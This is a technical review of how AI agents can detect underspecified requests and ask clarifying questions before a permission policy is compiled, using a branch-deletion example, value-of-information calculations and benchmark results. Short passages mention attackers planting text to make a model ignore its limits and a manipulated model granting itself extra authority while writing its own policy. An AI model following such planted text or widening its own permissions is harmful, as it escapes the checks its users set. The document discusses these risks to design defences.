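# Detecting underspecified requests and asking clarifying questions before an AI agent's permissions are fixed

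## What a request leaves open when it is turned into permissions

An AI agent combines a language model with software tools. The model proposes a step, such as a shell command, a file edit or a call to an online service. The surrounding program runs the step and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. People use agents to write code, run servers, sort email and book travel.

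What an agent can do depends on its access rights as well as its model's skill. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a model that reasons well may have no authority to act, while a weak model may have broad credentials. A permission policy is a set of machine-checkable rules stating which operations an agent may perform, on which resources and under which conditions. Ordinary software outside the model checks each proposed action against these rules and blocks any action they do not allow.

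The usual standard for such rules is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Organisations applied a coarser standard to human staff, giving each role a fixed bundle of rights, because no one could change a person's rights for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Agents' bundles can be even coarser. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user who connects an agent to the code-hosting site GitHub with a classic access token carrying the "repo" scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

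An agent's task, though, arrives as text, and software can turn that text into a permission policy before the agent acts, in what is called the compile step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) separates systems that predict a policy from the user's query or its context, systems in which an AI model derives the policy from an explicit specification, and systems that translate the specification by fixed rules. The intended benefit of all three is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however cleverly it reasons. They also share a difficulty, which is that people write requests expecting the listener to fill in what they leave out, and a rule cannot do that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) ranks turning goals into enforceable limits among the hardest problems in the field.

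### One request, three policies

A user might ask an agent to "delete the old branches in the payments repository." A repository holds a project's code and its history. A branch is a separate line of work inside it, made up of saved changes called commits. Developers merge a branch by adding its changes to the main version. Deleting a branch loses little if it has been merged, but can destroy work that exists nowhere else if it hasn't.

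At least three policies fit the sentence:

```
own-merged:    allow delete_branch in payments
               if merged and creator == requester

all-merged:    allow delete_branch in payments
               if merged

all-inactive:  allow delete_branch in payments
               if merged or no commit for 3 months
```

Any sensible version would add a rule protecting the main branch. The all-inactive policy counts a merged branch as inactive whatever its date, since the work on it has ended. All of these readings are plausible. GitHub's *Viewing branches in your repository* describes a list of branches the user has pushed to and a list of "stale" branches, which have had no commits in three months, and it recommends using the stale list to decide what to delete.

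Suppose the user created 6 of the merged branches, colleagues created another 20, and 9 unmerged branches have been untouched for four months. Then the own-merged policy allows 6 deletions, all-merged allows 26, and all-inactive allows 35. If the user had all-merged in mind, the all-inactive policy is an over-grant, because it allows the deletion of 9 unfinished pieces of work, which the user did not intend to allow. The own-merged policy is an under-grant, because it forbids deleting the colleagues' 20 merged branches, which the intended task requires. Let *W* be the actions the user is willing to allow, *N* the actions the task needs, and *P* the actions the policy allows. A policy is an over-grant if *P* contains an action outside *W* and an under-grant if *N* contains an action outside *P*, and the same policy can be both.

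Both terms are relative to a task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on instructions for agents, makes the same point about excess privilege. Sending a report to an outside address may be legitimate for one request and excessive for another, even when the code is identical.

### Wording and context

The payments request leaves out details, but no word in it has two dictionary meanings that matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates ambiguity, as in "bat", from cases where the meaning is clear but a detail is missing. If someone with three sisters says "I'm visiting one of my sisters", no phrase is ambiguous, but the listener still cannot tell which city they are going to. The word "old" in the request is also vague, because it has borderline cases. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna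 and Pezzelle, 2024) treats ambiguity as a special case of underspecification, the broader condition in which a sentence leaves open possibilities that non-linguistic information can settle.

For permissions, a request should count as underspecified when the request and the available context together fit more than one policy the user might want. The encyclopedia's example of ordering filet mignon shows why context matters. The order does not mention cooking, but a customer who gets raw meat will complain in a restaurant and not at a butcher's.

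The permissions that fit the payments request also depend on the team's conventions. If the team's written rule is that engineers delete their own branches after merging and leave everyone else's alone, only own-merged fits. If the team instead has a rota, and this week's engineer clears out everything inactive, the same request calls for all-inactive. Real conventions can settle part of the question. Hackney Council's *Managing our GitHub repositories’ branches* defines stale branches as those without a commit in three months and makes engineers responsible for removing the branches they create. This settles the age cutoff and strongly suggests that the requester means their own branches, though an engineer there might still want to keep an unmerged experiment.

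Nobody can label a request complete or incomplete from its wording alone, because that also depends on what the compile step can read. A user who assumes that the agent has seen the team's rules may not realise that anything is missing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a further source of information, the user's preferences, which a system can elicit directly or predict from context, though a prediction may be wrong. Taking conventions from a page that many people can edit is also a security risk, because any of them can widen the agent's permissions.

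### Which part of the policy is open

Access-control rules have few fields, so it is practical to sort gaps by the field they affect. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its fields from a model published by NIST, the US standards institute, which bases authorization decisions on the subject, action, object and environment. The subject here is always the user's agent, but an instruction can leave each of the other three open independently. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, tests agents that act without a compiled policy, so its error rates may not hold when a request is compiled into one. The classification still applies because a policy needs the same attributes.

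In the payments request, the user's word "delete" nearly settles the operation. A vaguer verb would leave it open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. The resource field covers the repository and its branches. Conditions cover age, merge status and creator, as well as details users seldom think to mention, such as when the permission ends. The *Model Spec* proposes a record of the agreed scope with entries for allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost, and requires a time limit on every scope. Without a time limit, a policy compiled for today's cleanup would still allow deletions next month.

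The kind of gap matters as much as the field it occurs in. The three branch policies illustrate open extent, where it is unclear how far an action may go and each broader reading includes the narrower ones. If the organisation had no repository called exactly "payments", only `payments-api` and `payments-web`, the request would have an open target, where it is unclear which object the user means and the possible readings do not overlap.

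When the extent is open, there is a cautious guess. Own-merged lies inside both of the other policies, so the user would accept every deletion it allows under any of the three readings. The drawback is unfinished work. This holds only if the list of readings is complete, since a user who wanted to keep her own merged release branches would object even to own-merged. When the target is open, there is no cautious guess. A policy for the wrong repository both over-grants and under-grants, and a policy for both repositories certainly over-grants. The policies for the two individual repositories have no permissions in common.

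### Why the sentence cannot serve as the policy

A system could avoid these problems by using the user's sentence itself as the agent's limit, without translating it into permissions, and relying on the model to interpret it case by case. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, see advantages in this approach. Non-specialists can write plain-language limits, which can express nuances that formal rules handle badly and suit open-ended tasks that nobody can reduce to a list of operations.

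They still conclude that natural language is not reliable enough to use alone. The meaning of a phrase like "private emails" depends on context, and this ambiguity is especially serious when two instructions conflict. An attacker can also plant text in a web page or document that persuades the model to ignore a limit. Relying on natural language also makes security auditing harder. Structured rules are definite enough for conventional software to enforce, even when an attacker has fooled the model.

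South and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the user writes limits in ordinary words, a model translates them into structured rules about resources, and the user reviews the result. In their example, the user allows access to the directories about "projectAlpha" and bars the financial folders, and the model writes a rule denying "financials2023". The user may have meant more than that one folder. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in "old", and writing the rule in a formal language does not make it correct. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors and that review gets harder as policies grow. They leave testing such translations to future work, so their argument supports structured enforcement but does not show that the structured rules will match what the user wanted.

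*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds the objection that, if the working model writes its own policy, a manipulated prompt could lead it to grant itself extra authority in the step meant to limit its permissions.

### Filling the gap

When a system turns the request into permissions, it can ask whose branches the user means. It can also choose without asking, and allow the agent to delete either all inactive branches or only the user's own merged ones. It can state an assumption, such as that "old" means the user's own merged branches, and let the user correct it. Or it can start the agent with read-only access and decide the deletion rights once the agent has listed the branches.

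Silent resolution occurs when the system picks a reading, broad or narrow, without telling or asking the user. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, a paper on how people and programs interpret sentences, points out that heuristics for interpretation work fairly often, but a system that depends on them cannot detect an ambiguity even when doing so would help.

Stating an assumption is similar to asking a question. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which a user wants a business trip booked. The assistant proposes a scope (non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000, everything finished within 24 hours) and waits for approval. The user has to read the assistant's guesses but can correct several at once. If the assistant stated the same assumptions and started booking immediately, it would be relying on the user to notice any mistakes in time.

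Postponing the decision makes sense when work on the task reveals which permissions it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes this as common for general-purpose agents. Postponing also means more interruptions later. OpenAI wants a scope to resolve the most consequential uncertainties without unnecessary interaction, which is reasonable but gives no threshold for when to ask. The best response depends on how likely each reading is and how serious each mistake would be.

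### Questions and prompts

Agents already interrupt their users, but these interruptions may not resolve unclear requests. Most product designs distinguish clarifying questions, in which the agent asks the user which reading of the request they meant, from permission prompts, in which the agent asks the user to approve or reject one proposed action while it is working.

According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude agent, the same piece of code handles both tool calls and clarifying questions. For a tool call, the application returns "allow" or "deny". For a clarifying question, it returns the user's choice among options that the model has written. The model can ask up to four questions at a time, with two to four options for each. Qoder, another maker of coding agents, similarly says that the user decides whether to allow an operation when asked for permission,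 and supplies the actual answer when asked a question.

In the payments case, a clarifying question would be "Only your own merged branches, or everyone's?" A permission prompt would be "Allow deletion of `refund-retry`?" If the request covers all inactive branches, there could be 35 such prompts. Each answer settles one branch, and a no doesn't show whether the user objects to the deletion because of the branch's age, its owner or its unmerged state, unless the user explains. South and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without proper review.

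A user can change the policy while approving a single action. Anthropic's system lets the user save a rule with the approval so that matching calls skip the prompt next time. A user who is thinking only about `refund-retry` may accept a rule that covers much more.

### Why timing matters

Software that enforces a policy also enforces any misreading in it. Suppose the user wanted to delete all merged branches, but the compile step produced a policy that allows deleting all inactive ones. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's unmerged branch that has had no commits for four months. The checker allows the command because the policy permits deletion, the repository is the right one and the branch meets the age condition. The log records a compliant action, and an alarm that compares actions with the policy can't catch the error, because the error is in the policy. The agent might still look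 inside the branch, find a half-finished refund feature and stop, but the rules don't require it to.

Users tend to notice permissions that are too narrow sooner than ones that are too broad. Under the own-merged policy, the agent deletes six branches and is refused on the seventh. If the agent reports the refusal, the user can then widen the policy.

This favours asking before the compile step finishes, but asking as early as possible is not always best. The user and the system may not realise that two names match "payments" until something has searched the organisation's repositories. Anthropic's planning mode partly addresses this by having the agent explore the code and ask its questions before it proposes a plan. Waiting longer can make asking impossible, because in the same product the helper agents that a main agent starts cannot ask the user clarifying questions.

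The compile step can happen more than once. When a user follows one task with another, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) suggests, as one option, resetting the agent's context and predicting the policy again. If the user of the payments repository then writes "now do the same for the ledger", the system has to decide whether "the same" includes its earlier reading of "old", even if the ledger team keeps its branches for a year.

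## When a question is worth its cost, in theory

Asking the user which branches she means by "old" takes a little of her time and delays the cleanup. Guessing wrong could destroy a colleague's unfinished work, or it could just lead to a refusal that she fixes in a minute. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, these are all losses on a single scale. A system should ask when the loss it expects to avoid by hearing the answer is greater than the loss from asking.

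*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents should ask questions during long tasks, traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Rao and Daumé used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions.

### The rule and its symbols

Let θ stand for the reading the user has in mind. The system cannot see θ, but it has a belief *b*(θ), which is the probability it gives to each possible reading. Let *a* stand for a policy it could compile, and *L*(*a*, θ) for the loss if that policy is in force when the user meant θ. The loss is zero when the policy fits. A system that chooses silently does best by picking the policy with the lowest expected loss:

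```
silent loss = min_a Σ_θ b(θ) · L(a, θ)
```

Here Σ_θ means a sum over all the readings, and min_a means the smallest result that any policy gives. If the system asks a question *x* and hears the answer *y*, its belief changes to *b*(θ | *y*), and it picks the best policy for the new belief. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability *p*(*y*):

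```
loss after asking x = Σ_y p(y) · min_a Σ_θ b(θ | y) · L(a, θ)

value of x = silent loss − loss after asking x

ask x if value of x > c
```

The last symbol, *c*, is the cost of asking, in the same units as the losses. It covers the user's time and any delay to the task. If several questions pass the test, the system asks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most.

A question about the request is worth at most the value of perfect information, which is the value of a truthful answer that reveals θ completely. When a fitting policy has zero loss, this value equals the silent loss, because a perfect answer removes all of it.

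*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule above to language-model agents, but maximises utility instead of minimising loss. The agent recalculates after every answer and acts once no remaining question is worth asking.

### The payments request with numbers

The probabilities and losses in this example are invented. Suppose the system assigns probability 0.5 to own-merged, 0.3 to all-merged and 0.2 to all-inactive. Each step broader than the user intended adds a loss of 30, and each step narrower adds a loss of 5. The loss for a policy that is too narrow is small because the user is at her desk, sees the refusal and widens the policy.

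Now suppose the same request starts an unattended overnight job. A refusal stops the work until morning, so the loss for each step of under-grant becomes 50, while everything else stays the same.

| Policy chosen silently | Expected loss, user present | Expected loss, overnight |
|---|---|---|
| own-merged | 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5 | 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 35 |
| all-merged | 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 16 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 25 |
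| all-inactive | 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 39 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 39 |

If the system doesn't ask, its best choice is own-merged while the user is present and all-merged overnight. A perfect answer is worth 3.5 in the first case and 25 in the second. If interrupting the user carries a penalty of 10 on this scale, the system should compile own-merged without asking during the day and ask before she leaves in the evening.

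The system is equally unsure in both cases. Its beliefs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its best guess has a 50% chance of being right. Under a rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure", the system would ask in both cases and waste a question during the day. Lowering the threshold to 40% would prevent both questions, including the useful one. No threshold on uncertainty alone can separate the two cases, because they differ only in the losses.

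### Choosing the question that tells the most

Much of the work on clarifying questions nevertheless starts from uncertainty. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, treat a question as an experiment and choose the one with the highest expected information gain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written *H*, which is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For a request *S* and possible solutions *h*, the gain from question *x* is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards:

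```
EIG(x) = H[p(h | S)] − Σ_y p(y | x, S) · H[p(h | S, x, y)]
```

The true probabilities *p* are those of the person who set the task, and the model has no access to them, so Kobalczyk and colleagues treat every solution that satisfies the stated requirements as equally likely. The best yes/no question is then the one that splits the remaining solutions in half. A question with more options can yield more information, but in the extreme it lists every solution, and the user has to read them all.

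In practice, the model first writes a sample of solutions that fit the request, then several candidate questions. It works out which answer to each question would be consistent with each solution, and the program picks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly. The user's answer becomes a new requirement and the process starts again. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions, so their method relies more on producing solutions.

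They first tested this on a guessing game with 15 animals and ten yes/no questions, played by older OpenAI models. They scored each method from 0 to 10 by how high the right animal ranked among the model's guesses. After ten questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 with the method and 4.9 when it just wrote a question. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 and 5.5. It also scored 6.6 when it wrote five questions and chose one itself, so the calculation added little for this model.

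The other test was programming, where each question was a test case for the code. A binary question was whether a stated output was right, and an open question was what the output should be. After four binary questions on each of 48 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, 85.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's solutions were correct with the method and 70.8% without it. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 81.5% and 79.6%. Kobalczyk and colleagues observe that the advantage shrinks in more capable models. Their results on the harder APPS benchmark don't fit that pattern, since the method added about 12 points for GPT-4o-mini (75.3% against 62.9%) and about 9 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

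The answers in the programming test came from running a correct reference program, so they were always right. Kobalczyk and colleagues don't model wrong answers or "I don't know." They also give every question the same cost and don't settle when to stop asking, the decision that matters most in a compile step.

Information gain can rank questions poorly for the payments request. "Only your own branches?" and "Unmerged ones too?" each separate one of the three readings from the other two, so they tie at 0.92 bits if the readings are equally likely. But with the invented probabilities and losses, the ownership question is worth 2.5 during the day and 16 overnight, while the unmerged-branches question is worth 2 and 10.

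### Value of information for tool arguments

In *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) study a problem closer to permissions, because their agent asks about the arguments of a tool call. These are the values the tool needs, such as a file name, a date or a telephone number. Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their permitted values, and this often resolves ambiguity in the user's wording. For example, suppose a user has two contacts named Alex, only one of them with a work number, and asks to call "Alex from work". An agent that looks only at the words may ask which Alex the user means, but the contact list makes the question unnecessary.

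Their system, SAGE-Agent, has a model propose candidate tool calls and mark unknown arguments. An argument that the user specified has certainty 1. An unknown argument with, say, four permitted values has certainty 1/4, and one with unlimited values gets a tiny number. The certainty of a call, π(*k*), is the product over its arguments. The agent then values a question by how much it expects the answer to raise the certainty of the best call:

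```
EVPI(x) = Σ_y p(y) · max_k π(k | y) − max_k π(k)

score(x) = EVPI(x) − λ · (earlier questions about the same arguments)
```

Suri and colleagues call the first quantity the expected value of perfect information, although it measures the value of the answer to only one question, which may leave other arguments open. The agent asks the question with the highest score. It stops asking when that score falls below a set fraction of the best call's certainty, when the best call is certain enough to run, or when it has used up its questions. In the experiments, λ was 0.5 and the fraction was 0.1.

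This is the general rule with a loss of 1 for every wrong call and 0 for the right one, so a mistaken telephone call and a mistaken deletion count the same. For the payments request, with the invented probabilities, a question that settled which reading was right would raise the best guess's chance of being correct from 0.5 to 1. The question would therefore be worth 0.5, both during the day and overnight. The penalty applies only to repetition, so the first question about any argument carries no penalty, and SAGE-Agent would ask in both cases.

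To test the system, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, which covers document editing, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and file management. It contains 213 ambiguous requests, 241 explicit ones and 198 that would fail if the agent carried them out as written. They created some of the ambiguous requests by hiding up to three arguments of a successful tool call and having GPT-4o write a request without them. A language model given the user's full intent simulates the user and answers the agent's questions. Coverage is the share of tool calls that match the correct call in every argument.

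| Method, with GPT-4o, on ambiguous requests | Coverage | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Information gain, adapted from Kobalczyk and colleagues | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Prompt to look for ambiguities first | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Standard agent shown the tool schemas | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Much of the improvement in coverage came from showing the agent the schemas. Scores varied widely between tasks, so SAGE-Agent's four-point lead over that simpler method is less certain than its reduction in questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, it led the best alternative by only two points, again with fewer questions. It still asked an average of 1.08 questions about explicit requests, which were designed to need no clarification, and about 40% of its calls on ambiguous requests were wrong.

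ClarifyBench checks the calls an agent makes, about four per task, while a permission policy sets the range of calls it may make. The arguments of a call resemble the resource and condition fields of a policy, so asking about them one at a time should also work at the compile step. The scoring carries over less well, because a call with one wrong argument is wrong, whereas a policy can be slightly too narrow or far too broad.

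### Tests that count the stakes

Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent that uses the full rule adjusts to different stakes. In one guessing game, the agent had to pick an animal from 100 for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to pick a diagnosis from 15 diseases for a reward of 10, starting from real doctor-patient conversations. The competing methods either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, and the researchers tried nine settings to find the best one for each.

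The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across these games, flight recommendation and online shopping. With Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and a cost of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 in the guessing games, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. It did worse at higher costs, scoring −0.96 at 0.20 per question, where an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate inputs, the rule should on average score at least as well as never asking, so the model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

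Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) directly compared value of information with information gain in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They built two versions of the same assistant, changing only the measure it used to judge clarifying questions, and gave both ambiguous factual questions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the version using information gain gave answers of similar quality but asked more clarifying questions. That version and another that asked until its uncertainty fell far enough asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many as the version using value of information.

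Their rule also accounts for what happens after a mistake. If the user can easily correct an answer, acting is a way to learn what she wants. In a test with a small Llama model, the value-of-information assistant needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it, while all the other methods needed more.

Such corrections can repair a grant that was too narrow, but they work less well for one that was too broad, because the agent may have deleted the branch before the user notices.

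A capable model may not weigh all this without an explicit calculation. In the same experiments, ordinary agents built on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and even fewer at higher settings for reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the extra reasoning goes into writing a better answer. In a separate test on cooking tasks, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions. All the users in these tests were simulated.

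### Careless answers

The calculation so far assumes that every user answers correctly. Suppose a share *q* of users always choose the broadest option, perhaps to get rid of the question, and the rest answer correctly. If the system takes each answer at face value, the first group receives all-inactive whatever they meant, at an expected loss of 39. If asking adds no loss of its own, the average loss across all users is then 39*q*.

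With the user present, choosing own-merged without asking loses 3.5, so asking is worse once *q* exceeds 3.5/39, or about 9%. Overnight, the best choice without asking loses 25, so asking is better until *q* reaches about 64%. If asking itself adds a loss of 10, the overnight limit drops to about 38%.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' stored knowledge of user preferences, proves a similar rule for a system that can accept something, reject it or ask. Let *e* be the chance that the system's best decision without asking is wrong, κ the cost of a question and ε the chance that the answer is wrong. The system should ask when *e* is greater than κ + ε. For example, if its best decision without asking is wrong 20% of the time, answers are wrong 10% of the time and the cost of a question equals that of a 5% chance of error, it should ask, because 20% is greater than 15%.

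The proof requires answers to be wrong equally often in both directions. Users who always pick the broadest option break that condition, and for permissions their errors are all of the more harmful kind, granting too much access. *CAPTURE* itself states that the theorem doesn't show how accurate real answers are.

In principle, a question that takes no time or effort can never make matters worse, since the system can ignore the answer. Suppose the user is present and the system knows that *q* is 9%. When someone chooses all-inactive, there is about a 74% chance that they mean it. With these losses, 74% is too low to justify the broad policy, so the system does best by compiling own-merged anyway. Its expected loss falls to about 2.1, compared with 3.5 for not asking. But this overrides an explicit choice that most of those users meant. A product that did this would soon lose their trust,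 so the calculation that takes answers at face value is probably more realistic.

### When the target is open

Own-merged works as a default because the three branch policies are nested. An open target has no such default because its readings share no permissions. Suppose the user wants her own merged branches deleted from "payments", and the organisation has two matching repositories, `payments-api` with a probability of 0.6 of being the one she means and `payments-web` with 0.4. The invented costs stay the same, with access to an unintended repository counted as one step of over-grant and no access to the intended one as one step of under-grant.

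| Policy chosen silently | Expected loss, user present | Expected loss, overnight |
|---|---|---|
| `payments-api` only | 0.4 × 35 = 14 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| `payments-web` only | 0.6 × 35 = 21 | 0.6 × 80 = 48 |
| both | 30 | 30 |
| neither | 5 | 50 |

When the user is present, the best policy without asking a question is to grant nothing, so the agent cannot start. Overnight, it is to grant both repositories, which is certain to give the agent more access than it needs. A perfect answer is worth 5 when the user is present and 30 overnight, somewhat more than in the branch example.

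During the day, then, the system may as well ask immediately, because an agent with no permissions will have to come back to the user anyway. Careless users pose a different risk when the question is about the target. If the question lists only the two repositories, nobody can answer by choosing everything, but a user who clicks the first name without reading may send the agent to the wrong repository.

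### Where the numbers would come from

A real compile step would need a probability for each reading, and a model's own probabilities may be unreliable. In the animal game, Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried weighting the sampled solutions by the model's probabilities instead of treating them as equal. GPT-3.5-turbo's score after ten questions fell from 6.2 to 4.1, which was lower than its score with no calculation. Dong and colleagues asked models to state their probabilities and found that these were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diagnoses.

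Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a model propose possible intents and then score how well each fitted the conversation. This method fails if the model never proposes the right intent, since reweighting the others can't add it.

For an open extent, rough probabilities are often good enough. If each step of over-grant costs *o* and each step of under-grant costs *u*, widening the narrowest policy by one step lowers the expected cost only when the probability of the narrowest reading is below *u*/(*u* + *o*). In the payments example, that threshold is 14% with the user present. Even if the system's estimates were badly wrong and the true probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, own-merged would still be the best choice without asking. A perfect answer would be worth 5.5 instead of 3.5, still less than the interruption cost of 10. Overnight, the threshold is 62.5%, close enough to the system's estimate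 of 50% that moderate errors can change the decision.

The losses are harder to obtain. Dong and colleagues assigned the rewards of 1 and 10 themselves, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a model grade each possible answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a more exact approach for planning problems. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, turns each decision into an optimisation problem and uses a solver to calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

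Software can do part of that for permissions. It can list the 20 branches on which own-merged and all-merged differ, and the 9 that only all-inactive would add, but it can't calculate what those 9 are worth to the people who wrote them. The loss from an over-grant also depends on whether the agent uses the extra permission. A loss of 30 might represent a one-in-ten chance of losing 300, and that chance rises if an attacker can influence the agent. An under-grant causes a loss whenever the task needs the missing permission.

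The burden a question places on the user is just as uncertain. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question and acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort remains an open problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize a message by length once it exceeds a word limit. Neither penalty reflects whether the user is in a meeting or has already answered ten questions that day.

### Showing the estimate of intent

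Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a system cannot verify a user's intent. They separate two questions a system faces when it authorizes an action: whether the action follows the rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted files, and whether it does what the user wanted. Software can answer the first with a yes or no and check the result afterwards. It can only estimate the answer to the second, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it directly.

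Bhatia and Neuman propose reporting the two results separately, with a pass or fail for the rules and an openly uncertain score for the match with intent. They object to the word "verified", a form of which appears in the name of Mastercard and Google's "Verifiable Intent" standard for purchases by agents. They accept that the standard's cryptography is sound for amounts, merchants and times, but fear the name will lead users and regulators to think it also verifies what the buyer wanted.

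Bhatia and Neuman argue that even a score nobody can validate is better than a false guarantee, because it shows the user the uncertainty. But they also warn against sending a bare trust score from one company's agent to another's, because engineers tend to treat such a number as fact. A user shown "80% match" may do the same. Showing her the alternatives would help more. For example, the system could tell her that it has read "old" as her own merged branches, which allows 6 deletions, and that other readings would allow 26 or 35.

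They also doubt the thresholds that determine when a system acts. To calibrate a threshold, developers need to know how often past estimates were right, but they usually have only feedback and acceptance rates, which may show what users tolerated rather than what they meant. The argument is strong for vague goals but weaker for the payments request, where the user probably knows whether she wanted her colleagues' branches deleted and could say so. Benchmarks such as ClarifyBench avoid the problem by fixing the intent in advance, but thresholds calibrated on invented users may not work for real ones.

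Bhatia and Neuman would tie the required confidence mainly to whether an action is reversible. Reversibility captures much of the harm from granting too much permission, but not the difference between day and night in the payments example. Deleting a branch is equally permanent at either time, and only the harm from a refusal changes. Their opening case shows how large that harm can be. An agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, the letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification and a full bank history, and a security monitor correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit without getting to decide which loss she would accept.

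They also suspect that developers will require less certainty about intent if mistakes become easy to undo, since developers benefit from fewer interruptions while others bear the harm from errors. This is a hypothesis from a position paper without experiments. If it is right, it matters who sets the loss values. If a developer enters 5 for an over-grant where the user would have entered 30, the system will ask less and grant more, even though its calculation will look correct.

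## Tests of whether models notice an incomplete request

The value-of-information rule needs a list of possible readings before it can compare their consequences. If the compile step identifies only one reading of "old", the rule assigns no value to asking a question, and the system compiles the policy immediately. The system therefore needs a detector to find the gap first. A detector can miss a gap by treating an underspecified request as complete, or it can trigger a needless question about something that the request or its context had already settled. A useful test has to measure both errors, because a detector that flags every request never misses a gap.

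Early tests used short factual questions. The AmbigQA dataset (2020) showed that more than half of the questions in a standard collection have several plausible answers, according to Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). CLAMBER (2024) sorted ambiguous queries into types. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), CLAMBER showed that models struggled to ask good questions even when they detected the ambiguity. Newer tests give agents tools and pair incomplete tasks with versions the agent should act on. *AgentAbstain* does this for missing parameters and ambiguous instructions, so it can check whether an agent asks when the answer would affect its action.

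### Asking a model to classify the request

The simplest detector is a prompt that gives a model the request and its context and asks whether more than one reading is plausible. If the model answers yes, the system asks the user to clarify. Su and Cardie tested this on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, with ten older models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families. Most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous questions but were noticeably worse at recognizing the unambiguous ones. GPT-4, by contrast, correctly classified roughly 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

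Adding Wikipedia passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question clear, and did not help them recognise the ambiguous ones. The same could happen at the compile step, where a team page that only mentions stale branches might make "old" seem defined.

When Su and Cardie gave the models the questions without asking about ambiguity, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. A system that relies on a model to judge whether a request is missing information therefore has to ask for that judgement separately.

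The models also explained ambiguity differently from people. They cited identity too often and scope too rarely. Identity is ambiguous when, for example, several fictional characters share the name Ben Stone. Scope is ambiguous in the question of where fighting happened in the First World War, since the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. Identity corresponds closely to an open target, and scope to an open extent. With the payments request, such a classifier might detect that two repositories match the name but miss that "old branches" has a narrow and a broad reading. An answer of "yes, ambiguous" alone wouldn't show what was missed, so the system should also have the model write out the readings.

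### Sampling several readings

Another method is to have a model interpret the request repeatedly and measure how much the interpretations differ. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tests a version in which a model writes several possible clarifications, a model merges those with the same meaning, and a program calculates the entropy over the resulting groups. The merging matters because differences in wording don't always reveal a conflict in meaning, as *CLAIM* (2026) points out.

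For permissions, ordinary software can run each sampled policy against the current list of branches and group the policies that allow the same deletions. Suppose ten samples produce own-merged five times, all-merged three times and all-inactive twice. The entropy is about 1.5 bits, and the system asks the user a clarifying question. If the model writes all-inactive ten times, the entropy is zero and the system doesn't ask, although the request is just as incomplete.

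If a model always reads requests broadly, its samples will agree on an ambiguous request just as they would on a clear one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) states the underlying assumption that independent samples will contain the alternatives if the model recognises the ambiguity. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives an example of confident error, in which a small model misread "bug" in a software text and the entropy of its prediction was low. That experiment measured the model's probabilities directly instead of drawing samples, but a confident misreading would also produce samples that agree.

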